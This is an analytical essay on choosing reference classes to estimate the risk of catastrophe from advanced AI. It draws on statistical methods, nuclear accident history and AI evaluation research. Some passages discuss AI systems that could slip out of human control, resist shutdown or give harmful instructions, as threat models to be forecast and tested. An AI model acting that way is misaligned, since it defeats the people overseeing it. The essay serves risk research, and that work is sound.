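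Adjusting for every available feature can also mislead. Lindley and Novick keep the same numbers but replace treatment with the variety of a plant, recovery with a high yield, and sex with whether the plant grew tall. The overall figures now seem right to use, because a farmer choosing seed wants the variety with the better yield and can't pick the plant's height in advance. The same counts support opposite decisions in the two cases, so the forecaster needs some understanding of how the features affect each other before deciding which to adjust for.

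### Which cases are relevant?

Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, asks which other cases are relevant to a given case and shows how much the answer can matter. He returned to the scans of dyslexic children and picked one location, 60 units from the back of the brain, where the two groups of children differed by 2.3 standard errors after an adjustment for distance. He then estimated the true difference there five times, each time using data from a narrower set of locations.

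| Distance from the back of the brain | Locations | Estimated true difference | Standard error | Chance that the true difference exceeds 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 15,443 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 40–80 | 10,462 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50–70 | 5,249 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 55–65 | 2,401 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 19% |
| 60 | 186 | 1.32 | 0.15 | 20% |

More relevant classes usually give less precise estimates, and here the narrowest class has a standard error more than three times that of the broadest. But the estimates differ from each other by far more than any of the standard errors, so reporting only one row and its standard error would leave out most of the uncertainty.

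Efron had already adjusted every reading for distance, the one feature known to matter, and found that this helped but was "not a cure". He thinks choosing the relevant cases is partly a scientific question, and he hopes neuroscientists can answer it but isn't sure they can. Forecasters of AI risk have fewer experts to consult and no large set of similar cases.

### Discounting doubtful cases

Statisticians who design clinical trials face a practical version of this problem. They want to reuse data from control patients in earlier trials so that fewer new patients have to go without the drug, but hospitals and patients may have changed since. Several of their methods give the old data less weight than the new data.

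A *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. At 1, each old case counts in full, and at 0 it counts for nothing. For simple counts, this shrinks the old record without changing its rate. If the old record has *x*₀ accidents in *n*₀ years of use and the new system has *x* accidents in *n* years, the estimate is

(*ax*₀ + *x*) / (*an*₀ + *n*),

provided that the forecaster's initial prior adds almost no information of its own. The table uses an invented record of 10 accidents in 1,000 years of use for older technologies.

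| Value of *a* | Estimate with no record for the new system | Estimate after 2 accidents in 20 years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 7.0% |

Giving earlier cases less weight lets a forecaster's estimate change faster in response to the new system's own record. Until there is such a record, the estimate stays at 1%, however doubtful the earlier cases are. Counting past technologies at a tenth of their normal weight is therefore not, by itself, a reason for a higher or lower estimate.

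A *meta-analytic-predictive prior* uses the data to set how heavily earlier trials are discounted. The statistician fits a hierarchical model to several earlier trials and uses its predictive distribution as the prior for the new one, so trials that disagree with each other count for less. The *robust* version mixes this prior with a very vague one, with a weight of perhaps 20% on the vague part. If the new results are far from the old ones, updating by Bayes' theorem shifts weight to the vague part, and the old trials lose most of their influence.

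Some trials that test one drug on several types of cancer give each type a probability of being exchangeable with the others and a probability of needing a separate prior. Efron describes a similar "opt-out" for unusual cases. In his example, the case of interest has a reading of 5, and 47 of 50 comparison cases have lower readings. He starts with a 5% chance that the case doesn't belong with the others, and the data raise it to 8.8%. The chance that the true value is above 5 then goes up from 18% to 21%.

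### Seventy per cent comparable

The same method works for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a new AI system is comparable with earlier technologies, which would imply a 1% risk of a serious accident in a year of use. If it isn't comparable, the forecaster's separate prior is 20%. The estimate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

Only 0.7 of those 6.7 percentage points come from the record of earlier technologies. The other six are the product of two numbers the forecaster made up. The next table keeps the separate prior at 20% and changes the other two inputs.

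| Chance that AI is not comparable | Class rate of 0.1% | Class rate of 1% | Class rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 12.8% |

In the middle row, a twentyfold increase in the class rate raises the estimate by about a fifth, while doubling the chance that AI is not comparable nearly doubles the estimate. The separate prior matters just as much as that chance. Cutting the prior from 20% to 10% lowers the estimate from 6.7% to 3.7%. A forecaster could therefore spend months carefully refining the class rate from the history of technology and end up with almost the same estimate.

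Efron's data changed his mixing weight, and a track record for the new system would change the weight used here too. The calculation below treats 1% and 20% as fixed yearly rates.

| Record of the new system | Chance that it is not comparable | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6.7% |
| One year, no accident | 26% | 5.9% |
| Ten years, no accidents | 5% | 1.9% |
| One year, one accident | 90% | 18.0% |

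A system that nobody has built stays in the top row. The risk of extinction also stays there in one important respect, because nobody would survive to use the bottom row. Other evidence, such as a test of whether a system resists being shut down, could shift the weight, but the forecaster would have to say how much more likely that result is if the system isn't comparable than if it is. There is no record of past cases that gives this ratio either.

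### Is there any class at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor would not be surprised that most of the 6.7% is guesswork. They place forecasting problems on a spectrum from coin tosses through car accidents to political upheavals, and put extinction from AI beyond the far end. They object to governments acting on such forecasts, though not to making them as an academic exercise, and they accept that past technologies and disasters offer qualitative lessons. When a state restricts the release of open AI models, the people it burdens may reasonably ask for a justification, and a forecaster's guess of 10% isn't a good enough one.

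They make an exception for asteroids, even though no human has seen a catastrophic impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because physics connects an asteroid's size to the frequency and energy of impacts. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is more optimistic about finding reference classes for events that look unique. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, places a Greek exit in several nested classes, including negotiation failures, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. He takes the same view of the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even these events are far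 less unusual than extinction from AI.

States had broken treaties and replaced currencies before 2015, so a Greek exit from the euro would have been a new combination of familiar events. Parts of the AI question are also familiar, since companies have often released products with known faults and regulators have often been slow to respond. Tetlock's approach should work reasonably well for those parts. It is much less useful for judging whether people could regain control of a system that outperforms them, which is what makes AI different from a faulty car.

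Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also leaves governments with a decision, because allowing a release is itself a policy, and it is hard to defend without some view that the risk is tolerable. A government can rely less on the risk estimate by favouring measures that would be worthwhile at 0.1% as well as at 10%. For measures that are worthwhile only at 10%, it still has to judge how high the risk is.

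One proposal is to treat predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on a futurist mailing list, a participant suggested collecting such predictions and counting how many came true. A regression could then account for the other features of each prediction. Another participant objected that if the class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up" and call the result an outside view. The objection seems too strong, since someone could collect those predictions and check them. But the class would mix predictions of AI catastrophe with predictions of perpetual motion, and it would mostly measure how reliable people are when they announce something unprecedented.

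### A normal technology or a second species

Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that AI is a normal technology. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will arrive gradually as organisations work out how to use it. Their view allows for large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Grouping AI with electricity is in slight tension with the claim that AI extinction has no reference class. If AI belongs with electricity, electricity's record, which contains no extinctions, is evidence about AI. The two positions are compatible if history supports a judgement about what kind of thing AI is but not a precise probability. In the mixture, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the chance that AI is comparable with past technologies well above 70%, but would refuse to give an exact figure.

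Others think AI is better compared to the arrival of a more capable species. According to this *second-species argument*, humans owe their position on Earth to their intelligence rather than to strength or speed. Gorillas survive only where humans let them, although few humans wish them harm. If humans build systems much more intelligent than themselves, and those systems pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, human survival could likewise depend on what the systems allow.

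One objection to comparing AI and humans with humans and gorillas is that gorillas didn't design humans. Developers choose what an AI system learns from, test it before release and can switch it off. They also train it largely on human writing, so it need not be as alien as a separate species. People who favour the species comparison answer that these advantages help only if the methods of control keep working on a system that is better than its makers at getting round them. Past technologies provide little evidence about that, since none was better than its makers at getting round controls.

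The species class also has less data than it appears to. A forecaster can count how many of the thousands of species that have lived alongside humans died out, but a single newcomer, humans, caused all those extinctions. The class is therefore closer to one example of a more capable newcomer arriving than to thousands.

Each comparison captures one feature of advanced AI and misses another.

| | Less capable than those already in charge | More capable than those already in charge |
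|---|---|---|
| Designed by those already in charge | Past technologies | Advanced AI |
| Not designed by them | Most new species | Humans |

A regression with two predictors could estimate the top right cell from the other three, but only by assuming that being the designer lowers the risk by the same factor however capable the newcomer is. The two sides disagree about that assumption. Large organisations are the closest real case for the cell, because people design them and they can do more than any individual. But organisations also depend on people to staff them, and can do little if those people leave.

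### Reference class tennis

On internet forums, this disagreement became an argument about the outside view itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, set out his objections in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts the experiments on planning. In one, students in Japan expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. He thinks it makes sense to ask a student when they finished last time and ignore their excuses, because each new essay is like "another ball, at random, from the same barrel".

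Yudkowsky thinks people cite these experiments to support comparisons that the experiments don't justify. One forum member had dismissed a future explosion in machine intelligence by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson used a different class, past jumps in the rate of growth. Human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these jumps, Hanson extrapolated to a new era with a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky offered a third class, made up of the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggests that anyone expecting business as usual will look foolish. He called this exchange of competing classes *reference class tennis*.

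Yudkowsky's test is whether the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. This is roughly the everyday version of exchangeability, and the reference classes proposed for AI fail it. He prefers to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions, which avoids false precision but doesn't produce a probability. A forecaster who needs one will have to use another method.

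Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He sees the inside and outside views as a continuum. He cares mainly about whether the concepts in a forecast have proved useful elsewhere, and he asked for the track record of "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much they imply about AI. He thought the invention of farming implies very little when described that way.

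David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record in Tetlock's tournaments, argued in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that even ordinary questions rarely have one obvious reference class. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use the life expectancy of North Korean men (68) or the ages at which his brother (46), father (70) and grandfather (82) died. One could also class him with dictators who have small nuclear arsenals and saw what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but that class has no other members. Manheim concludes that people's models of the world determine which classes they consider, so he advises using several models.

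Readers wanted to know how to weight the reference classes, and one offered $100 for a solution. Manheim answered that weights are better than nothing but that a good model matters more. For example, someone who models a share price as a random walk will look up how much similar prices fluctuate instead of how high they are, and the exact choice of similar shares then makes less difference. But forecasters disagree about how to model AI. Someone who models it as a tool would naturally look up accidents per year of use, while someone who models it as a rival would look up the outcomes of contests between unequal competitors.

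*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends dropping the term “outside view”. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, so the other methods benefit from a reputation that reference classes earned. He does not object to reference classes, but he distinguishes them from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and a new species are analogies.

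A critical reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" but nobody stops using them, and that asking what someone means by "outside view" would be enough. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. The reviewer's milder advice seems sufficient, as long as people do ask. Asking separates answers that others can check, such as "I looked at 200 technologies and counted", from answers like "it sounds far-fetched".

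Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, objects to most of the analogies too. He thinks people choose analogies that suit a conclusion they have already reached, and that they would do better to describe AI systems directly. Reference classes can be abused in the same way, because forecasters also choose those. A forecaster can limit this by listing the candidate classes before looking up their rates, and by publishing the estimate from each. Readers who disagree about whether AI is more like electricity or the first humans can then apply their own weights.

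## Estimating from classes with no recorded catastrophe

Some reference classes proposed for AI contain no example of the outcome people fear most. No earlier invention has caused human extinction, for instance, so the base rate is zero, but using zero as the estimate would be a mistake. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because no one had ever reported a failure. An opponent replied that the risk might be very small but couldn't be zero. The estimate depends on the number of cases and on what the forecaster assumed before counting them.

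### What zero events can show

If each of *n* independent cases carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Seven safe cases are weak evidence against a 10% risk, because at that risk all seven would be safe 48% of the time. Eighty safe cases are strong evidence against it, because the chance of all eighty being safe would be about 1 in 4,600.

If *n* cases have passed without a catastrophe, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the risk of about 3/*n*. At that risk, *n* safe cases in a row would have only about a 5% chance, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, provided that *n* is above 30.

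A single best estimate requires a prior. Laplace's *rule of succession* treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, which gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe cases. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also common, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). In general, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* cases, so the estimate after *n* safe cases is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

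| Method | Formula | 7 cases | 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/*n* | 0% | 0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(*n* + 2) | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/*n* | 43% | 3.8% |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) | 35% | 3.7% |

Laplace's estimate is about twice the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate because it starts with one imaginary event instead of half of one. This difference would hardly matter if the class contained 20 real events, but with none, the numerator consists entirely of the imaginary event or half-event. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, note that statisticians call both priors "noninformative", although both put half their probability on rates above 50%. Few people would give even odds that an invention's risk of causing extinction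 is above 50%.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on actual knowledge. In their example, 167 patients have received a new X-ray contrast agent and none has had a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. A doctor who expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would estimate the risk at 0.022% after seeing these results.

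That is a sevenfold drop from 0.15%, which seems too much for such weak evidence. Even at the old agent's rate, 167 patients would most likely have had no reactions. The drop comes from the shape of the fitted prior, which combines a high chance of almost no risk with a small chance of a much larger risk. So an informative prior can also have effects its author didn't intend.

Upper bounds mislead people who use them in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after a screening programme had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average of the distribution that Winkler and colleagues thought reasonable. The cautious figure for the false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely.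 Similarly, using upper bounds for the risk of natural disasters that advanced AI might help prevent would make building such AI look more attractive.

### Widening a class with no events

Increasing the number of cases from 7 to 80 lowers the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate from about 6% to 0.6%. Suppose the 7 are inventions that could have killed vast numbers of people, such as nuclear weapons, and the other 73 are things like bicycles and zip fasteners. The formula uses only the number of cases, so adding the 73 lowers the estimate even though they provide no new evidence about the dangerous inventions.

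The lower figure, 0.6%, is a reasonable estimate for a technology drawn at random from the 80. If the 7 dangerous inventions each carry a 6.25% risk and the others carry none, the risk for a random technology is 7/80 × 6.25%, or about 0.55%. But 0.6% is about ten times too low for a new technology that the forecaster knows belongs with the 7.

Narrowing a class raises the estimate just as mechanically. A class with one safe case gives 25%, and an empty class gives 50%. Someone who treated 80 technologies as 80 separate classes, each with one safe case, would expect 20 catastrophes from the next 80 cases, even though the last 80 produced none. The 6% from seven cases also depends heavily on the prior, so it doesn't show that such inventions are dangerous.

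Dividing the same experience into smaller units makes little difference to the estimated risk. If each of the seven inventions has a fifty-year record, the forecaster can count 350 safe years. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate is then 0.14% per year, which compounds to 6.9% over fifty years, close to the 6.25% estimated per invention. The estimate falls sharply only when the forecaster adds experience from other technologies.

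### Counting only real trials

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) defines *n* as the number of "opportunities or exposures to the risk". Its example is a hospital that stops using heart monitors for low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack. If the first 100 patients have no cardiac arrests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk. The hospital could lower the bound to 0.3% by adding 900 patients with sprained ankles, but those patients would not have tested the policy.

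An invention counts as a trial only if it could have caused a catastrophe and people used it on a large enough scale for one to happen. A weapon that was never built is no evidence that using it would have been safe. The forecaster should decide which inventions count by what informed people could have known beforehand. Otherwise the forecaster may exclude inventions because they turned out to be harmless, which removes safe cases from the count and makes the estimate too high.

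The forecaster can count a doubtful case as a fraction of a case. When the risk is small, an invention with a 10% chance of having been a real trial counts as roughly a tenth of a case. The table counts the 73 added inventions this way and the other seven in full.

| Chance that each added invention was a real trial | Effective number of cases | Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 6.3% |
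| 5% | 10.7 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 14.3 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 43.5 | 1.1% |
| 100% | 80 | 0.6% |

When earlier cases include some accidents, discounting all the cases equally leaves their accident rate unchanged, as in the clinical trial methods. When they include none, discounting raises the estimate, because it reduces the number of safe cases but not the half event that the prior adds. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how relevant the earlier cases are, even before the new system has any record.

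### Could anyone have recorded the catastrophe?

If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Any list of past inventions will therefore include no human extinctions, whether the inventions were safe or humanity was lucky. Some researchers conclude that humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this argument to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and argues that historical frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of events that would leave no observers. In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Life tends to survive in histories with few eruptions, so survivors would find, on average, an eruption in only one of every 11 periods. The true rate is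 5.5 times the one in their geological record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out the evidence that survival gives about the rate. Suppose life has survived 11 periods, only one of which had an eruption, and compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with one of 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
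|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The original argument relies on the middle row. Survivors who see one eruption in 11 periods have some reason to suspect a higher rate, but their survival is much stronger evidence for a lower one. The 10% chance of surviving the one eruption is the same under both rates, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate when the record is long.

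Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same geological record, and Thomas sees no reason why their being survivors should change what that record shows about volcanoes.

The reply is convincing, though it depends on Thomas's assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. Correcting for observation selection can make little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom made this correction when they estimated how often a cosmic disaster might sterilise our region of space, and they found an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas's uncorrected calculation gives at least 4.5 billion.

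For inventions, rejecting survival as evidence altogether would have a much larger effect. The forecaster could learn nothing about extinction from either 7 or 80 safe inventions, so the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate would stay at its starting value of 50%. If Thomas is right, the safe cases count in full, provided they were real trials.

The argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that leave plenty of people to record them, such as wars, pandemics, reactor meltdowns, the extinction of other species, or a loss of control over AI that left people alive. For example, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. For events that killed 10%, the rate is about 0.2% per year. As *Against Anthropic Shadow* explains, the supposed bias grows as the chance of human survival falls.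 If humanity survives 99% of the events in some class, even the original argument implies an underestimate of only about 1%.

### Borrowing failures from other hazards

Engineers often need a failure rate for something that has never failed. One solution is to estimate a prior for that rate from similar hazards, some of which have caused accidents. *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes* (Quigley, Bedford and Walls, 2007) does this for 59 hazards that could derail a passenger train in Britain. Over six years, 54% of these hazards caused no events, and the rest caused 66.

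They assumed that each hazard has a constant rate per mile and that the rates of different hazards follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for quantities that can't be negative. The best fit was equivalent to a prior record of 0.43 events in 595 million train-miles. The 0.43 plays the same role as Laplace's one imaginary event, but it comes from data on the other hazards.

For a hazard with no events in 1.54 billion miles, the estimate is

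0.43 / (595 million + 1,540 million),

or about 2 events per 10 billion miles. With the traffic at the time, that means one event in about 19 years. This is partial pooling again, with a weight of 72% on the hazard's own record of zero and 28% on the average for all the hazards.

Quigley and colleagues also split the hazards into two pools by how many miles of traffic were exposed to them each year. They found that this made little difference to the estimates overall, but it matters for hazards with no events. With their fitted figures, the estimate for such a hazard rises from one event in 19 years to one in 11 in the less exposed group, and falls from one in 18 years to one in about 30 in the more exposed group. When they tested the hazard whose estimate had changed most, the data did not clearly favour either pool.

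They also warn that widening a pool to include extremely rare hazards that have never caused an event lowers the pool's average, and so the estimate for every other hazard in it. They suggest that experts assign hazards to pools before anyone calculates the rates, and on grounds other than the accident counts. Quigley, Hardman and colleagues add in *Merging Expert and Empirical Data for Rare Event Frequency Estimation* (2010) that the estimates are more accurate when the hazards in a pool are more alike.

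Nuclear engineers pool the records of different plants, so if a pump has never failed at one plant, failures of similar pumps elsewhere show what rates are plausible. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) takes general failure rates for components from the literature and updates them with data from the plant being studied. *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (Kaplan, 1983) uses Bayes' theorem for both steps, first to produce a general distribution of failure rates and then to update it with the record of the specific machine.

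Results from Kaplan's method can depend on technical choices when data are scarce. In *Two-stage Bayesian models*, Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) checked the software behind a German database of nuclear plant failures. The software can model failure rates with either a gamma or a lognormal distribution. The median estimates under the two distributions differed by less than 20% with 12 plants and 18 failures, but by a factor of four with three plants and one failure.

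Pooling similar pumps requires a weaker assumption than pooling different causes of derailment, but the items in either pool are much more alike than AI and gunpowder. Both methods also need failures somewhere in the pool. Bunea and colleagues point out that one empirical Bayes method for nuclear plants can't be used if every plant has zero failures. Kaplan's method could still produce a number, because it starts with a prior for the general distribution, but that prior would largely determine the answer. No class of technology has caused human extinction, so these methods can't estimate that risk from data. They are more promising for accidents that some technologies have already caused.

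### Nuclear reactors before and after the accidents

Nuclear power is a test case because engineers estimated the risk of a meltdown when they had very little experience, and later accidents showed how good the estimates were. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission hired a firm to estimate the risk from limited operating data. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the firm could rule out only rates above one major accident per 500 years of running a reactor. At that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average two major accidents a year.

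The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave a far lower estimate, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The study used *fault trees*, which break an accident down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and combined the probabilities of those failures. It did not base its estimate on the operating record of the kind of reactor it covered, which was about 200 reactor-years without a melt.

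*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compiled the later record of commercial reactors worldwide. By the end of 2012, these reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and had eight core-damage accidents, counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. Of the other five, two were at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany.

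| Basis of the estimate | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|
| Rule of three, no melts in 200 reactor-years (upper bound on risk) | 67 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, no melts in 200 reactor-years | 400 |
| Fault trees in the 1975 study | 20,000 |
| Worldwide record, eight accidents | 1,906 |
| Worldwide record, Fukushima counted once | 2,541 |

The simple zero-event estimate was about five times the later worldwide rate, and the fault-tree estimate was about a tenth of that rate. Neither was very accurate, but the simple estimate was closer. The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction, so its highest plausible rate was one in 4,000, which was still below the worldwide rate.

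The choice of class explains part of this gap. The study covered only the water-cooled designs then in use in the United States. The Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core. Excluding them leaves five of the eight accidents. Dividing those five by all 15,247 reactor-years understates the rate, because the total still includes reactors of the excluded designs, so the rate is at least one in 3,049 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident makes it at least one in 5,082. The study's estimate is still too low by a factor of at least four to seven.

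An American class would be narrower still. Three Mile Island is the only US accident on Raju's list. If about 100 reactors ran for thirty years, the study's rate implied a 14% chance of at least one accident, so the American record alone doesn't refute that rate. However, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a blog post, notes that the study did not analyse the design used at Three Mile Island. A class restricted to the designs it did analyse would exclude that accident too and leave even less experience to test the estimate.

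Widening the class helped the study's defenders. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in Nuclear Technology, compared the prediction with experience from US commercial reactors, then added similar reactors worldwide and finally US Navy reactors. It concluded that the study's central estimate could be too low by at most a factor of four. But naval reactors are smaller and have military crews, so their safe years may be weak evidence about commercial plants. The later worldwide rate, across all designs, was more than four times the estimate.

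The rest of the gap probably has more to do with the fault trees. According to a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the period, calculating realistic odds required enough data and engineers who could imagine every important route to a meltdown, which was difficult for an accident that had never happened. Fault trees can also go wrong by treating failures as independent. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

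Raju uses the historical record to reject the much lower accident rates that manufacturers claim for newer reactors, some below one per million reactor-years. He finds that the record doesn't fit their figures even after allowing for large safety improvements over time, which weakens the objection that accidents in older designs belong to a different class. This mismatch is a strong reason to distrust the method behind the figures, but it can't establish the true rate for a new design, which may be safer than the reactors that melted down.

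## Using the record of existing AI systems

AI systems already in use are the narrowest class with any record. Users send them billions of queries a day. Those queries are weaker evidence than their number suggests when set beside the 15,247 reactor-years behind the nuclear figures, because a few models handle most of them and none of these models is as capable as the systems that worry forecasters.

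### Runs, models and generations

A *run* is one session in which an AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, works on a task. Models released at about the same time with shared training methods form a *generation*, and all the generations make up AI. In a hierarchical model with these levels, the central estimate for an AI model with no runs comes from its generation, and the estimate for a new generation comes from AI as a whole.

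Evaluators already use partial pooling at the lower levels. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It treats each answer in a test as right or wrong. In their comparison of two AI models,

log-odds of a right answer = overall average + AI model + domain + subdomain.

Each of the last three terms comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread estimated partly from the data. A risk forecaster could use the same structure to model accidents instead of right answers.

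HiBayES uses the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Averaging all its answers gives about 78%, because there were about five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts overall performance about midway between the two domains. Safety records have the same problem, since the most heavily used AI model would dominate the average if all records were pooled.

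The gain over separate estimates is less clear. Luettgau and colleagues report that pooling pulled the subdomain estimates towards their domain averages, and that HiBayES gave wider ranges that reflected uncertainty better than conventional statistics did. But they compare 95% intervals from HiBayES with conventional ranges of one standard error, which are always narrower. A conventional 95% interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding score would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the 44% to 49% from HiBayES. They also didn't check whether pooled estimates predict new results better than separate ones.

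Their choice of prior also matters. For the spread between domains, they use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, half the smallest scale in the earlier AI example. The prior had little effect there because each domain had thousands of answers. But if a domain had only ten answers, five of them right, a spread of 0.1 would give its own data a weight of about 2%. They recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the prior has the most influence. For differences between AI models, their example with few repeats uses a wider scale of 0.5.

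Other evaluators use hierarchical models for narrower purposes. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used them because the same people rated its AI tutor several times, and treating those ratings as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pooled results across tests to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions.

None of this work provides the predictions a risk forecaster needs. Luettgau and colleagues suggest predicting an untested AI model's results from those of another model in the same family, but they leave this to future work, and predicting the results of the next generation of models is even harder.

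### From small tests to deployment

Even for a single AI model, a test of a thousand queries can miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at Anthropic for forecasting such failures. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

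The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

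| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |

Someone who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful answers, and could only have applied a zero-event formula such as the rule of three.

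Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sizes they tried. The misses could be very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

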